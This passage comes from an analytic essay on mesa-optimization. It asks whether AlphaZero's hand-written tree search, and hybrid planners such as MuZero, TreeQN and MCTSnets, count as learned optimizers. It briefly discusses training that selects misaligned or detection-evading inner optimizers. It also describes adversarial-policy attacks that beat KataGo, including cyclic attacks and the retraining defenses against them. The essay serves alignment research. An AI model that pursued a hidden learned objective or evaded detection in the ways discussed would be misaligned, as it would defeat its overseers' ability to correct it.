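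A learned search needs a different kind of explanation, in terms of selection pressure and *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training process to favor some models over others that fit the training data equally well. Hubinger said on AXRP that inductive bias was a reason for defining optimizers by their internal mechanism. Suppose that one model searches, another is a bag of heuristics, and the two behave identically in training. They have the same loss, although they may behave very differently elsewhere, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Predicting the result requires knowing how a search works internally, including how simple it is and how long it takes to run.

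A preference for simple models probably favors search. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for finding paths, so a training process that prefers short descriptions could produce a search even if it only ever saw one maze. A preference for fast models has the opposite effect, because a lookup table, though huge, gives its answer almost at once, while a search has to generate and compare options.

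The essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes how a bias toward simplicity could cause harm. Many short programs combine a very simple objective with an optimization process that can use vast amounts of computing power. If the simplest solution to a hard task is one of these programs, the bias will select it even if its objective is not the intended one.

For a search to be learned, gradient descent must also be able to reach it through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be present before it improves performance at all, in which case gradient descent may never assemble one. Programmers do not face this obstacle, because they can keep working on a tree search that cannot yet play chess until it is complete.

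These considerations suggest ways to make mesa-optimizers less likely, such as restricting the training tasks, avoiding tasks that involve modeling people, or penalizing long computations. Hubinger discussed one version, "STEM AI", on AXRP, which would work only on scientific and mathematical problems. None of these measures would affect whether AlphaZero has a tree search.

In the comments on *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, the forum user Vaniver thinks it useful to separate choices that a network settles from its own data from choices that an outside process settled for it, perhaps for a good reason. The outside process may itself involve a search. Vaniver's example is ReLU, a simple function that many networks apply at each neuron. Programmers put it there by design, but arguably the machine learning community as a whole found it by searching. The same could be said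 of Monte Carlo tree search. The history of a research field may explain why AlphaZero uses tree search, but the inductive bias of gradient descent does not.

A more serious difficulty is that the question of whether a network is an optimizer may have no clear answer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* calls this question very hard to answer for most networks. It says learned optimizers will mostly be complicated stacks of heuristics that borrow from several clean optimization procedures. Human chess players, similarly, do not run a textbook tree search in their heads. If so, researchers cannot count how often training produces optimizers. They could still ask how much search-like computation a network does and why training favored it, but AlphaZero's hand-written loop would still be irrelevant to those questions.

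### Search and design

A person deciding whether to trust part of a system can ask how it came about. In *Search versus design* (2020), Flint contrasts two ways of engineering. In *search*, engineers specify an objective, and an optimization process evaluates many candidates and keeps the one that ranks highest. In *design*, engineers build something from materials they understand and keep reorganizing it into parts that make sense separately. Each part comes with what Flint calls a "helpful story", a simple and accurate account of it. For example, a programmer who uses a database has to know about rows and tables, but not where each bit sits in memory.

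Flint uses "search" to mean a way of producing things, so in AlphaZero's case the term refers to gradient descent. The tree search, despite its name, is a product of design.

Flint's main example is sorting. Suppose lives depend on a program that must sort lists of integers without ever making a mistake. A neural network might pass every test, but the tests only cover lists up to some length and integers up to some size, which leaves infinitely many cases untested. Before trusting the network, Flint would want to take it apart and work out what each piece does. A person who writes a sorting algorithm by hand, however, can explain why it works on lists of any length.

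AlphaZero's selection rule resembles the hand-written algorithm. Its formula shows that a neglected move's bonus recovers as the program visits other moves, in any position of any game. The value head is more like the sorting network. It helps to describe the head as a whole as predicting the result, but nobody designed its internal parts to have explanations of their own, and the main reason to trust it is its record. Vaniver draws the same contrast in the comments on *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, saying that design comes with a "story for why the design will work", while search yields what was out there when someone looked.

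People also trust designed parts partly because of their track record, though. The AlphaGo Zero team chose some of the search's constants by how well they performed, and Grill and colleagues published their account of what the search maximizes three years after AlphaZero. *Search versus design* also concedes that people can design things badly and tell false stories about them. While writing a small script, Flint took an error code to mean a login problem, as convention suggested, when it meant that a project did not exist yet. Products of search are not always tangled, either. Trees and human bodies have subsystems, although biologists still do not fully understand them after centuries of study.

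A weaker form of the contrast between hand-coded and learned search still holds. The designers of the tree search had a reason to expect it to work before they tried it, since examining promising moves is more useful than examining hopeless ones. Grill and colleagues could then start their analysis from a formula, whereas anyone analyzing a learned search would first have to recover the formula from the weights.

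It is less clear how much a good explanation of the search helps. Another commenter under *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* studies a possible general AI with a legible, hand-coded learning algorithm. The commenter writes that all the problems of safety and alignment are still "really really hard" for such an AI, though an opaque learning algorithm would be even worse. Much the same seems true of AlphaZero, on a much smaller scale. Explaining the tree search removes one source of doubt but leaves the value head as hard to understand as before.

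### A difference in kind or in degree

The reasons based on surprise, access and design all depend on what people know about a search, which varies from case to case. Researchers who had fully mapped a learned search might understand it better than an old hand-written one that nobody maintains. On these grounds alone, it would make more sense to grade searches by how well people understand them than to exclude every hand-coded one. Reuse does not justify excluding them all either, because a hand-coded search with a broad enough world model could plan deceptively.

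Only the argument from explanation supports a difference in kind between learned and hand-coded search. Gradient descent either selected a search procedure or did not, and it did not select AlphaZero's tree search. Neither better interpretability tools nor worse documentation would change this. Because gradient descent selects a learned search, training could make that search better at avoiding detection, but it could not rewrite a hand-coded one.

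Whether a search was learned or hand-coded does not necessarily affect how dangerous it is. The requirement that the search be learned is useful for studying what training produces, but it matters much less to someone who mainly wants to know whether a system will competently pursue the wrong objective.

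## The objection that a learned objective is enough

Rohin Shah questioned whether the search has to be learned. Shah had expected that only the objective would have to be, and asked what applies to learned search algorithms that does not apply to hard-coded ones. Shah also asked how hard-coding the search could help, given that the risk comes from a misaligned inner objective. Mikulik replied that this part of the paper argued only that hard-coding might prevent mesa-optimization, not that it would make a system better aligned. The paper's later discussion of alignment does claim that hard-coding could prevent some but not all kinds of pseudo-alignment, so the worry remains. If a hard-coded search with a bad learned objective is as dangerous as a mesa-optimizer, programmers gain little by hard-coding the search to avoid mesa-optimization.

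The objection rests on four premises:

- Mesa-optimizers are dangerous because they can competently pursue an objective that differs from the base objective.
- Any search can do this if training produced its objective, no matter who wrote the search.
- Training produced the objective of AlphaZero's search.
- A term for this danger should cover every system that has it.

If all four are true, AlphaZero should count as a mesa-optimizer.

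The premise about danger leaves out optimizers that nobody planned, but it describes inner alignment failures well enough. It is also plausible that it doesn't matter whether a search was learned or hand-coded. On AXRP, Hubinger said that once a model selects its outputs by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. He was talking about learned models, but the same reason applies to hand-coded search.

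Whether training produced AlphaZero's objective is a factual question about the program, and the answer changes over the course of a game.

### What AlphaZero's search optimizes

The search compares moves by Q, which averages the value head's outputs for unfinished positions with the results of any finished games. For any move a,

Q(a) = (1 − w) · V(a) + w · R(a)

Here w is the share of simulations through move a that reached a finished game, R(a) is the average result of those games, and V(a) is the average of the value head's outputs in the other simulations. Gradient descent shaped V but had no effect on how the rules score a finished game, although the policy head influences which finished games the search reaches.

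In the opening of a chess game, almost no continuation ends within 800 simulations, so w is close to 0 and the search maximizes a learned number. A few moves before checkmate, w can be large. With unlimited simulations, w would approach 1 in every position. This is because a game of limited length has a finite number of unfinished positions, and the network evaluates each one only once, when the search adds it to the tree, while a finished game returns its result on every visit. Visits would also keep shifting toward the better moves for each side. Q would therefore approach the result of perfect play, as long as the policy head gave no move a probability of exactly zero.

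In that limit, the network affects how quickly the search finds the answer but not what the answer is. One could call the network a cache, because it stores approximate answers so that the search doesn't have to work them out. But no computer can search chess or Go from the opening to the end of every line, so early in a real game nearly all the numbers used to choose a move come from the network.

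According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the value function learns to predict which player will win "if AlphaGo plays both sides". AlphaZero's value head has the same kind of training target. A high value can therefore be correct for self-play even if the position loses against perfect play, because the program would usually miss the win when playing the other side. The same value could be a bad guide against a different opponent.

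### A forced loss in the two-move example

In the earlier example, the policy head gave move A a prior of 0.7 and move B a prior of 0.3. Every simulation through A returned 0.1, and every simulation through B returned 0.4. After seven simulations, B had 4 visits and A had 3.

Now suppose B loses by force. To keep the tree simple, let each player have only one legal move at every turn after B. The first four positions on this line are unfinished, and the value head gives each of them 0.4 from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. In the fifth, the game is over and that player has lost. Each visit to B reaches one position further along the line, so the first seven simulations go as before.

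| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Value returned | Q of B afterwards | Visits so far, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.563 | 0.598 | B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3–4 |
| 8 | 0.595 | 0.570 | A | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4–4 |
| 9 | 0.520 | 0.580 | B | −1 | 0.12 | 4–5 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.278 | A | 0.1 | 0.12 | 5–5 |
| 11 | 0.487 | 0.286 | A | 0.1 | 0.12 | 6–5 |

A program that stops after seven or nine simulations plays B and loses, although after nine its tree already contains the lost game. A program that runs eleven simulations plays A.

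After the ninth simulation, w is 1/5 for B, and B's Q falls to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.12. This is still above A's average of 0.1, because four learned values outweigh one result from the rules. B's Q drops below A's only at the eighteenth simulation, when the search visits B again and gets another −1.

A longer line increases the delay. If B's first 100 visits return 0.4 before the search reaches the loss, B needs 28 more visits at −1 before its average falls below 0.1. In real positions, the opponent may also have dozens of replies, only one of which wins. If the policy head gives that reply a low prior, the search can run thousands of simulations on other replies.

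### Attacks on KataGo

Researchers have found positions of this kind by training programs to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains much as AlphaZero does and also combines a network with MCTS. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but it had no access to the victim's weights.

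The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. They then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training an adversary against the patched program produced a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole ring. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

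More search helped the victim, but the adversary still won most games. Wang and colleagues measured search in visits per move, which are roughly the simulations described above. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way.

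Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked KataGo again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), this time testing three kinds of defense. KataGo's developers had trained newer versions partly on positions with cyclic groups. The researchers trained another version over nine rounds, each time training it against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the updated version. They also trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the network's architecture. New or retrained adversaries beat all of these programs.

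| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic, victim gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
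| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

How much extra search helps the victim depends on the attack. The separately trained adversary became almost harmless when the victim had eight times as many visits, but other cyclic attacks still worked against far more search.

The errors seem to come from KataGo's learned network, which gave inaccurate evaluations to a hand-written search that was working as designed. Wang and colleagues found that the victim typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of a game it was losing. The prediction often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. They also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it, and found clear differences in a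 few channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way.

### Endgames with known answers

Go is too complex for anyone to say which move is best in most positions, so the KataGo games show the damage but not each mistake. Chess endgames allow a more exact test because tablebases list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to check Lc0, the open-source chess engine. It counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

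Search usually removed the network's mistakes. In endgames with a king and pawn on each side, the policy head of a strong network chose a wrong move in 20,884 of about 4.7 million positions. With 400 simulations, the engine chose a wrong move in 423, and it made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames.

In a few positions, the reverse happened. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy head slightly favors the pawn move, by 0.356 to 0.348, so the network plays correctly without search. But the value head rates the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 compared with 0.105 after the pawn move. With search budgets of up to 1,600 simulations, the engine follows the value head and plays the king move, missing the win. At about 2,200 simulations, the tree is deep enough to confirm the win and Q for the pawn move rises sharply. From 2,700 onward, the engine plays the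 pawn move. This is the same problem as in the forced-loss example, but in a real engine and with a missed win instead of a loss.

Haque and colleagues attribute such cases to errors in the value head. In another position, both the policy head and the value head favored a move that only draws, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning one. Deeper search eventually corrected the mistakes they studied in detail, but those mistakes occurred in positions with at most four pieces, where the end of the game is relatively close.

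In Go, search did not always find the correct move. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can work out. On 22 hard puzzles, a strong network chose a correct move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. As they raised the limit toward 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in deeper searches. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high for losing moves too, so the search had little basis for telling them from winning ones.

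### A wrong objective or a wrong estimate

These failures support the objection only if the value head is the program's objective. If the objective is to win the game and the value head estimates who will win, then KataGo had the right objective but its value estimates were wrong.

On AXRP, Hubinger distinguishes between two kinds of robustness. An agent that gets lost in an unfamiliar maze is not *capability robust*. The maze agent that goes efficiently to red objects instead of doors is capability robust but not *objective robust*. When KataGo loses its ring and then the game, this looks more like a failure of capability robustness than of objective robustness.

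A defender of the objection can say that, for most of each of these games, KataGo did very well by the standard of its own value head, because it kept reaching positions that the head rated as almost certain wins. On this view, those positions were KataGo's equivalent of the red objects.

More search can test whether the value head is a learned objective or an estimate of the game's outcome. Searching better for the wrong objective should not bring the program closer to winning, but a wrong estimate should improve as the search averages in more finished games. With more search, KataGo lost less often to the cyclic adversary, and Lc0 eventually found its winning pawn move. Both results favor the view that the value head is an estimate.

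In this test, however, a program with the same weights can behave as if it had the wrong objective at one search budget and the right one at a larger budget. Until the search reaches the end of the relevant lines, extra simulations mostly optimize the learned value harder. That is why 1,600 simulations could do worse than none in the chess position, and probably why deeper search hurt in the Go puzzle.

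Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *approximately aligned* if its objective matches the base objective except for errors in how the model represents it. Applying this category to AlphaZero would treat the value head's errors as a flaw in the objective. But they also allow for a robustly aligned system that makes mistakes with bad outcomes, which fits the view that the errors are bad estimates. Choosing between the two categories therefore requires first deciding whether the value head is an objective or an estimate.

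A comment in the discussion of *formal inner alignment prospectus* considers separating problems of "objective quality" from problems of "search quality". The commenter likes the distinction but doubts that it groups problems the way people have been trying to. AlphaZero's value head is hard to classify this way because it supplies the quantity to maximize in a shallow search but mainly helps a deep search reach finished games.

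AlphaZero's value head is better described as estimating a fixed objective. The program contains a hand-written score for finished games, and uses it instead of the network's output whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. Training never had to determine that winning is better than losing. Husna and Müller's results fit this description. KataGo often failed to find the move that gained most in a local fight, even when it found a move that won the game. In one set of 345 positions, a strong network with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but chose the locally best one only 73.8% of the time.

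This defense depends on AlphaZero having code that scores finished games. Suppose programmers deleted that code and stopped the search at a fixed depth. The weights would be the same, but nothing in the running program could override the value head, so it would be natural to call its output the objective. The same would be true of a hand-written planner that ranks plans by a learned prediction of human approval and never receives a final score to check that prediction against. The premise that training produced the objective, which is mostly false of AlphaZero, would be true of such a planner.

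### How far direct training helps

Hubinger and colleagues respond to the worry about such systems by arguing that programmers who write the search by hand can specify its objective or train it directly. KataGo's developers trained it directly. They knew that the network misjudged cyclic groups, so from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. If the search had been learned, they might not have known which weights encoded the estimate.

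Retraining protected KataGo against the original attack. Wang and colleagues' adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 visits per move. But Tseng and colleagues report that training that adversary further raised its win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defense. The adversary's new strategy was only a slight variant of its old one.

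The nine rounds of attack and defense had a similar result. Each new victim soon beat the previous round's adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the next adversary could usually find another kind of ring. Human players see little difference between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against. The network apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

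Since the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents that match its strength and way of reasoning may never learn about a mistake that both sides make. If so, the value head may have predicted its training games well, but those games contained too little about rings for the predictions to carry over.

Hubinger and colleagues concede this limitation when they write that a learned model of the base objective will be "underdetermined off-distribution". Many different value functions fit the same training games but disagree about unfamiliar positions. Mikulik also conceded to Shah that the learned objective might still be very incorrect off-distribution. The reply from Hubinger and colleagues therefore holds as a comparison. Direct training gives programmers a way to correct the objective, which they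 lack when the search is learned. It does not guarantee that the corrected objective generalizes, so Shah's worry remains for a planner without a hand-written final score.

A dangerous learned objective is not enough to make a planner with a hand-written search a mesa-optimizer. The objection assumes that "mesa-optimizer" is mainly a term for a danger and should therefore cover every system that has it. Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to ask when training produces a search, and a planner with a hand-written search provides no evidence about that, however bad its learned objective. A separate term for systems with learned objectives would let people discuss Shah's worry and still ask when training produces a search.

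Shah's version of the definition would also need a way to tell an objective from an estimate. For example, a navigation app might run a textbook shortest-path algorithm on travel times predicted by a neural network. The app's code is consistent with two objectives. If the objective is to minimize predicted travel time, the objective is learned and the app is a mesa-optimizer. If the objective is to minimize actual travel time, programmers chose it and the network only supplies estimates.

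## Systems whose search is partly designed and partly learned

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, has no hand-written score for finished games. Programmers still wrote its tree search, but it searches using a model of the game learned in training. In other systems training shapes more of the search, and in one family, MCTSnets, it shapes most of it. AlphaZero's search is easy to exclude from mesa-optimization because programmers wrote the whole procedure and kept it outside the network, but in hybrid systems one of these conditions can hold without the other.

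### MuZero: a hand-coded search through a learned game

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules of the game in AlphaZero's search with a trained network. The only rules it still takes from the real game are the legal moves for the current position.

The network has three parts. A representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function outputs a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's two heads. The search begins at the current hidden state and calls the dynamics function wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules of the game.

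Training runs the network forward for five steps along moves from recorded games and penalizes errors in the predicted policy, value and reward. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board, so the network can learn any internal rules that make these predictions accurate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) is one study of what those rules are.

In MuZero's tree search, the selection rule, the averaging of values, the number of simulations (800 in board games, 50 in Atari games) and the use of visit counts to choose a move are all hand-coded. Gradient descent does not pass through the tree. So on the strict reading, the tree search does not make MuZero a mesa-optimizer, though its network might contain a search of its own.

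MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program.

MuZero's search has no end-of-game score, which matters for Shah's objection that a learned objective is enough. The search can continue past the end of the game, where it relies on the network to keep predicting the same value. Deeper search therefore finds moves that are better under the learned model, but not necessarily in the real game. In Go, the learned model was accurate enough that MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero even when both searched for a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains from longer search stopped at about 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate there.

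AlphaZero and MuZero run nearly the same search code, and both have the same status under the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization. If a learned objective were enough to make a system a mesa-optimizer, there would be a much stronger case for calling MuZero one than AlphaZero.

### Planning built into the layers

MuZero's search runs outside its network and calls it, whereas value iteration networks and TreeQN plan inside the network. Gradients are therefore backpropagated through the planning steps when these two are trained.

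Value iteration is a classic planning method that calculates how much reward an agent can collect from each state. It repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, P is the probability of arriving in state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. For example, an agent might move along a corridor where stepping onto the goal earns 1, other steps earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. All values start at 0. The first round gives the cell next to the goal a value of 1, the second gives the next cell 0.9, and the third gives the one after that 0.81. Cells farther away are still at 0, so an agent standing there has no reason to prefer either direction.

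Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that a round of value iteration resembles part of an image-recognition network. It computes weighted sums over neighboring cells, as a convolution does, and then takes a maximum over actions. They built K such rounds into a network, fixing the number of rounds, the maximum and the use of the same weights at every cell. Training set those weights, which stand in for the transition probabilities. It also set a component that reads the map and gives each cell a reward, and a last layer that turns the resulting values into a move.

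Tamar and colleagues trained the network only on examples of correct moves, yet it learned to assign positive rewards to goals and negative ones to obstacles. On new 28 × 28 maps, it reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary convolutional network.

The fixed number of rounds is a limitation, because more distant goals need more rounds and training must then backpropagate through all of them. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) addresses this problem. The learned parts can also fail even when the planner works as designed. According to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), training does not fully teach the network which moves are impossible, and the agent often gets stuck.

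Tamar and colleagues write that their networks "learn to plan", and *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes the aim as learning "the entire planning procedure implicitly". By the 2019 definition, both descriptions are too strong, because people wrote the planning procedure, and training produced the small world it plans in.

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes TreeQN, a network that builds a small tree. The network encodes the current state and predicts the next state and reward for every action. It repeats this from each predicted state down to a fixed depth, at most three in the experiments. It then estimates the values at the bottom of the tree and passes them back up. At each branching point, it takes a weighted average that favors higher values, whereas an ordinary planner would keep only the best value. For example,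 branches worth 1 and 0 combine to about 0.73. The average lets gradient descent adjust every path, while a plain maximum would let it adjust only the best one.

In TreeQN, the tree's depth, the expansion of every action and the averaging rule are hand-coded, while the encoder, transitions, rewards and values are learned. It scored higher on average than a comparable network without a tree in eight of nine Atari games.

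Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer by design, but Farquhar and colleagues, who designed it, are more cautious. They write that, without extra training to make its predictions realistic, TreeQN can be seen as a method with no model of the world whose layers are merely arranged in a tree. They also found that the agent frequently did not take the actions in its highest-scoring branches. Some changes of plan are normal, since the agent builds a new tree at every step, but the trained layers may be doing something other than comparing real plans. Programmers can evidently write a search procedure into a network without knowing whether the trained network uses it to search.

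The argument that AlphaZero is not a mesa-optimizer relied partly on its search being outside the network. That part also fails for TreeQN, because the tree is inside the network and the loss is computed on the whole tree's output. Gradient descent therefore selected a neural network that runs a planning procedure, which sounds very much like a mesa-optimizer.

The word "finds" in the definition still excludes TreeQN. Every setting of TreeQN's weights runs the same tree procedure, so gradient descent had no role in finding that procedure. Read strictly, the definition excludes MuZero, TreeQN and value iteration networks alike. For TreeQN and value iteration networks, though, the exclusion depends entirely on who wrote the procedure, because the procedure's location is no longer a reason to exclude them.

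### Gradient descent as the planner

Universal Planning Networks come from Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*. A simulated robot receives an image of the current scene and an image of the scene it should bring about. An encoder turns both into points in an abstract space, and a dynamics model predicts how actions move the current point. The planner starts with a random sequence of actions a, predicts where it leads, and measures the distance L from there to the goal. It then changes the actions to shorten that distance:

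a ← a − α ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the actions, and α is the step size. After a set number of these updates, the robot carries out the plan or just its first action.

The system uses gradient descent to adjust the plan when the robot acts. During training, it also uses gradient descent to adjust the weights of the encoder and the dynamics model so that the finished plans match an expert's actions. Programmers fixed the planner's update rule, the number of updates and the formula for distance, but training determined the space in which the planner measures distance, and therefore what counts as close to the goal.

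More planning improved performance on a task where a robot arm reaches around obstacles. A network trained on 20,000 demonstrations succeeded 38% of the time with 40 planning updates and 64% with 160. The expert succeeded 73% of the time.

Strictly speaking, the hand-coded planner again does not make the system a mesa-optimizer. But the system lacks one advantage of hand-coded search, because Srinivas and colleagues did not train its objective directly. Their training compares only the planned actions with the expert's, so it corrects the learned distance only where the distance affects those actions. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same nested arrangement for mesa-optimizers. A distance that measured the wrong thing would incur no loss if it led to the expert's actions on every training example.

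Srinivas and colleagues could find the objective, which is harder in a fully learned search. They plotted the learned distance and saw that it accounted for obstacles, rating some places near the arm as farther from it than places that were physically more distant. They also removed the learned distance from the planner and used it as a reward for training other robots. A distance learned from a simple point-shaped robot helped train a four-legged one to get around obstacles.

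### MCTSnets: a designed loop with learned steps

In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) kept the outline of Monte Carlo tree search and replaced most of its rules with neural networks. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Each node in the tree holds a vector of 128 numbers, where AlphaZero would store visit counts and average values. A simulation proceeds as follows:

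1. Starting at the root, a *simulation policy* reads the vector at each node and chooses which action to explore. A perfect simulator of the puzzle supplies the next position.
2. At a position not yet in the tree, an *embedding network* produces a first vector.
3. On the way back to the root, a *backup network* updates each node's vector using the vector of the node below it.

After the last simulation, a *readout network* turns the root's vector into probabilities for the available moves.

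Gradient descent trains these networks together to predict good moves, using examples from an ordinary tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. Gradients pass back from the readout through the backups to the embeddings, but not through the choice of which action to explore, because that choice is a random draw. Guez and colleagues therefore trained the simulation policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that reduced the error of the final prediction.

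With 25 simulations per move, the system solved 84% of levels. With the same number of simulations, ordinary tree search with a learned value network solved about 30%, and a stronger version with a learned policy and an AlphaZero-style selection rule solved about 65%. The system also did better than a copy whose simulator never changed the position, so it was using what it found in the tree.

The programmers wrote less of this search than of any other in the series, but they did not write less of every part:

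| Part of the search | MuZero | Value iteration network | TreeQN | Universal Planning Network | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Simulation of consequences | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Fixed |
| Scoring | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned distance | Learned |
| Combining results or improving the plan | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Learned |
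| Allocation of effort | Fixed rule with learned priors | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Learned |
| Stopping | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Final choice of action | Fixed | Learned | Fixed | Fixed | Learned |

### Did training select the search steps?

In MCTSnets, each step of the search is clearly either designed or learned, but the search as a whole is not clearly one or the other. Programmers chose the order of the steps, the simulator and the number of simulations. Through training, the system learned how to choose which branches to explore, combine the simulation results and select a move.

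One way to judge these systems overall is to ask what each would do with random weights. AlphaZero and MuZero would still direct their visits toward moves with a high Q, TreeQN would still favor the higher of its values, and a Universal Planning Network would still shorten a distance, although all these quantities would be meaningless. A value iteration network would still take the best action at each cell, though its untrained last layer might not use the result. All of these systems therefore contain an optimizer before training starts, even though it isn't useful yet.

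An MCTSnet with random weights would still visit positions and update vectors, but it would have no basis for favoring some options over others. The programmers did not designate any of the 128 numbers in each vector as a score. If a trained MCTSnet meets the definition of an optimizer, training must have produced the part that makes it one.

The exclusion therefore doesn't settle whether MCTSnets are mesa-optimizers. It covers only hand-coded optimizers, and the hand-coded loop in an MCTSnet is not an optimizer by itself. Mikulik's footnote about learned optimizers that count as hard-coded doesn't clearly apply either, because it requires programmers to have kept track of the objective, and the programmers of MCTSnets did not.

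Whether a trained MCTSnet is a mesa-optimizer depends on what its networks learned. Guez and colleagues measured how well it played but did not test whether any of its numbers work as a score. A version that explored at random still performed reasonably, so much of the skill must lie in the embeddings, backups and readout. These might compare options by a score or might do something less like search. Guez and colleagues describe the system from "two distinct but equivalent perspectives", as a search algorithm and as a neural network. The exclusion of hand-coded search depends on which of these gradient descent produced, but in an MCTSnet it produced parts of a single system that fits both descriptions.

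### The argument from gradation

Someone who thinks the exclusion is arbitrary can turn these systems into a series of small changes that starts with AlphaZero:

1. An automatic method tunes a constant in the selection rule, as the AlphaGo Zero team did.
2. A trained model replaces the rules of the game, as in MuZero.
3. Gradient descent sets how strongly the planner favors the best branch when it combines values. Farquhar and colleagues considered this for TreeQN, but it made no difference to the results and they left the setting at 1.
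4. Each round of planning gets its own weights, so training can make the rounds differ. Tamar and colleagues tried this with value iteration networks.
5. Networks take over exploration, backup and the final choice, as in MCTSnets.
6. Programmers remove the planning structure and train an ordinary deep network. Tamar and colleagues point out that an ordinary convolutional network with K layers could in principle carry out the same computation as theirs.

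If the ordinary network in the last step did learn to carry out value iteration, it would be a clear case of a mesa-optimizer, while AlphaZero's tree search is a clear case of hand-coded search. Yet no single step between them seems to turn a designed search into a learned one, and anyone who finds a step too large can divide it further. According to this argument, we choose where to draw the line rather than discover it.

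The boundary between designed and learned search can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a truckload is clearly a heap and a single grain is not. AlphaZero is a very clear case of hand-coded search. If the vagueness of the boundary were a reason not to exclude AlphaZero from mesa-optimization, it would equally be a reason not to include a network that had learned value iteration from scratch.

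The systems in this series also can't be placed on a single scale from designed to learned, because MuZero learns to simulate consequences while an MCTSnet relies on a perfect simulator. The steps between them are uneven too. The test with random weights shows a large change at the fifth step, where the system is no longer an optimizer before training.

That change can also be made gradual. Suppose a search scores each move by (1 − ε)Q + εu, where Q comes from the hand-coded average, u comes from an untrained network, and ε runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier two-move example, Q was 0.1 for move A and 0.4 for move B. If u is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the search prefers B, the move with the higher Q, as long as ε is below 0.3. This threshold would be different in another position, so there is no single ε at which the system as a whole stops optimizing Q.

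The argument from gradation is therefore right about systems in the middle of the series, but it casts little doubt on the cases at either end. A researcher counting how often training produces mesa-optimizers would need a convention for classifying systems like MCTSnets, but not for AlphaZero or MuZero, because training cannot change their selection and backup rules.

### Is AlphaZero a hybrid?

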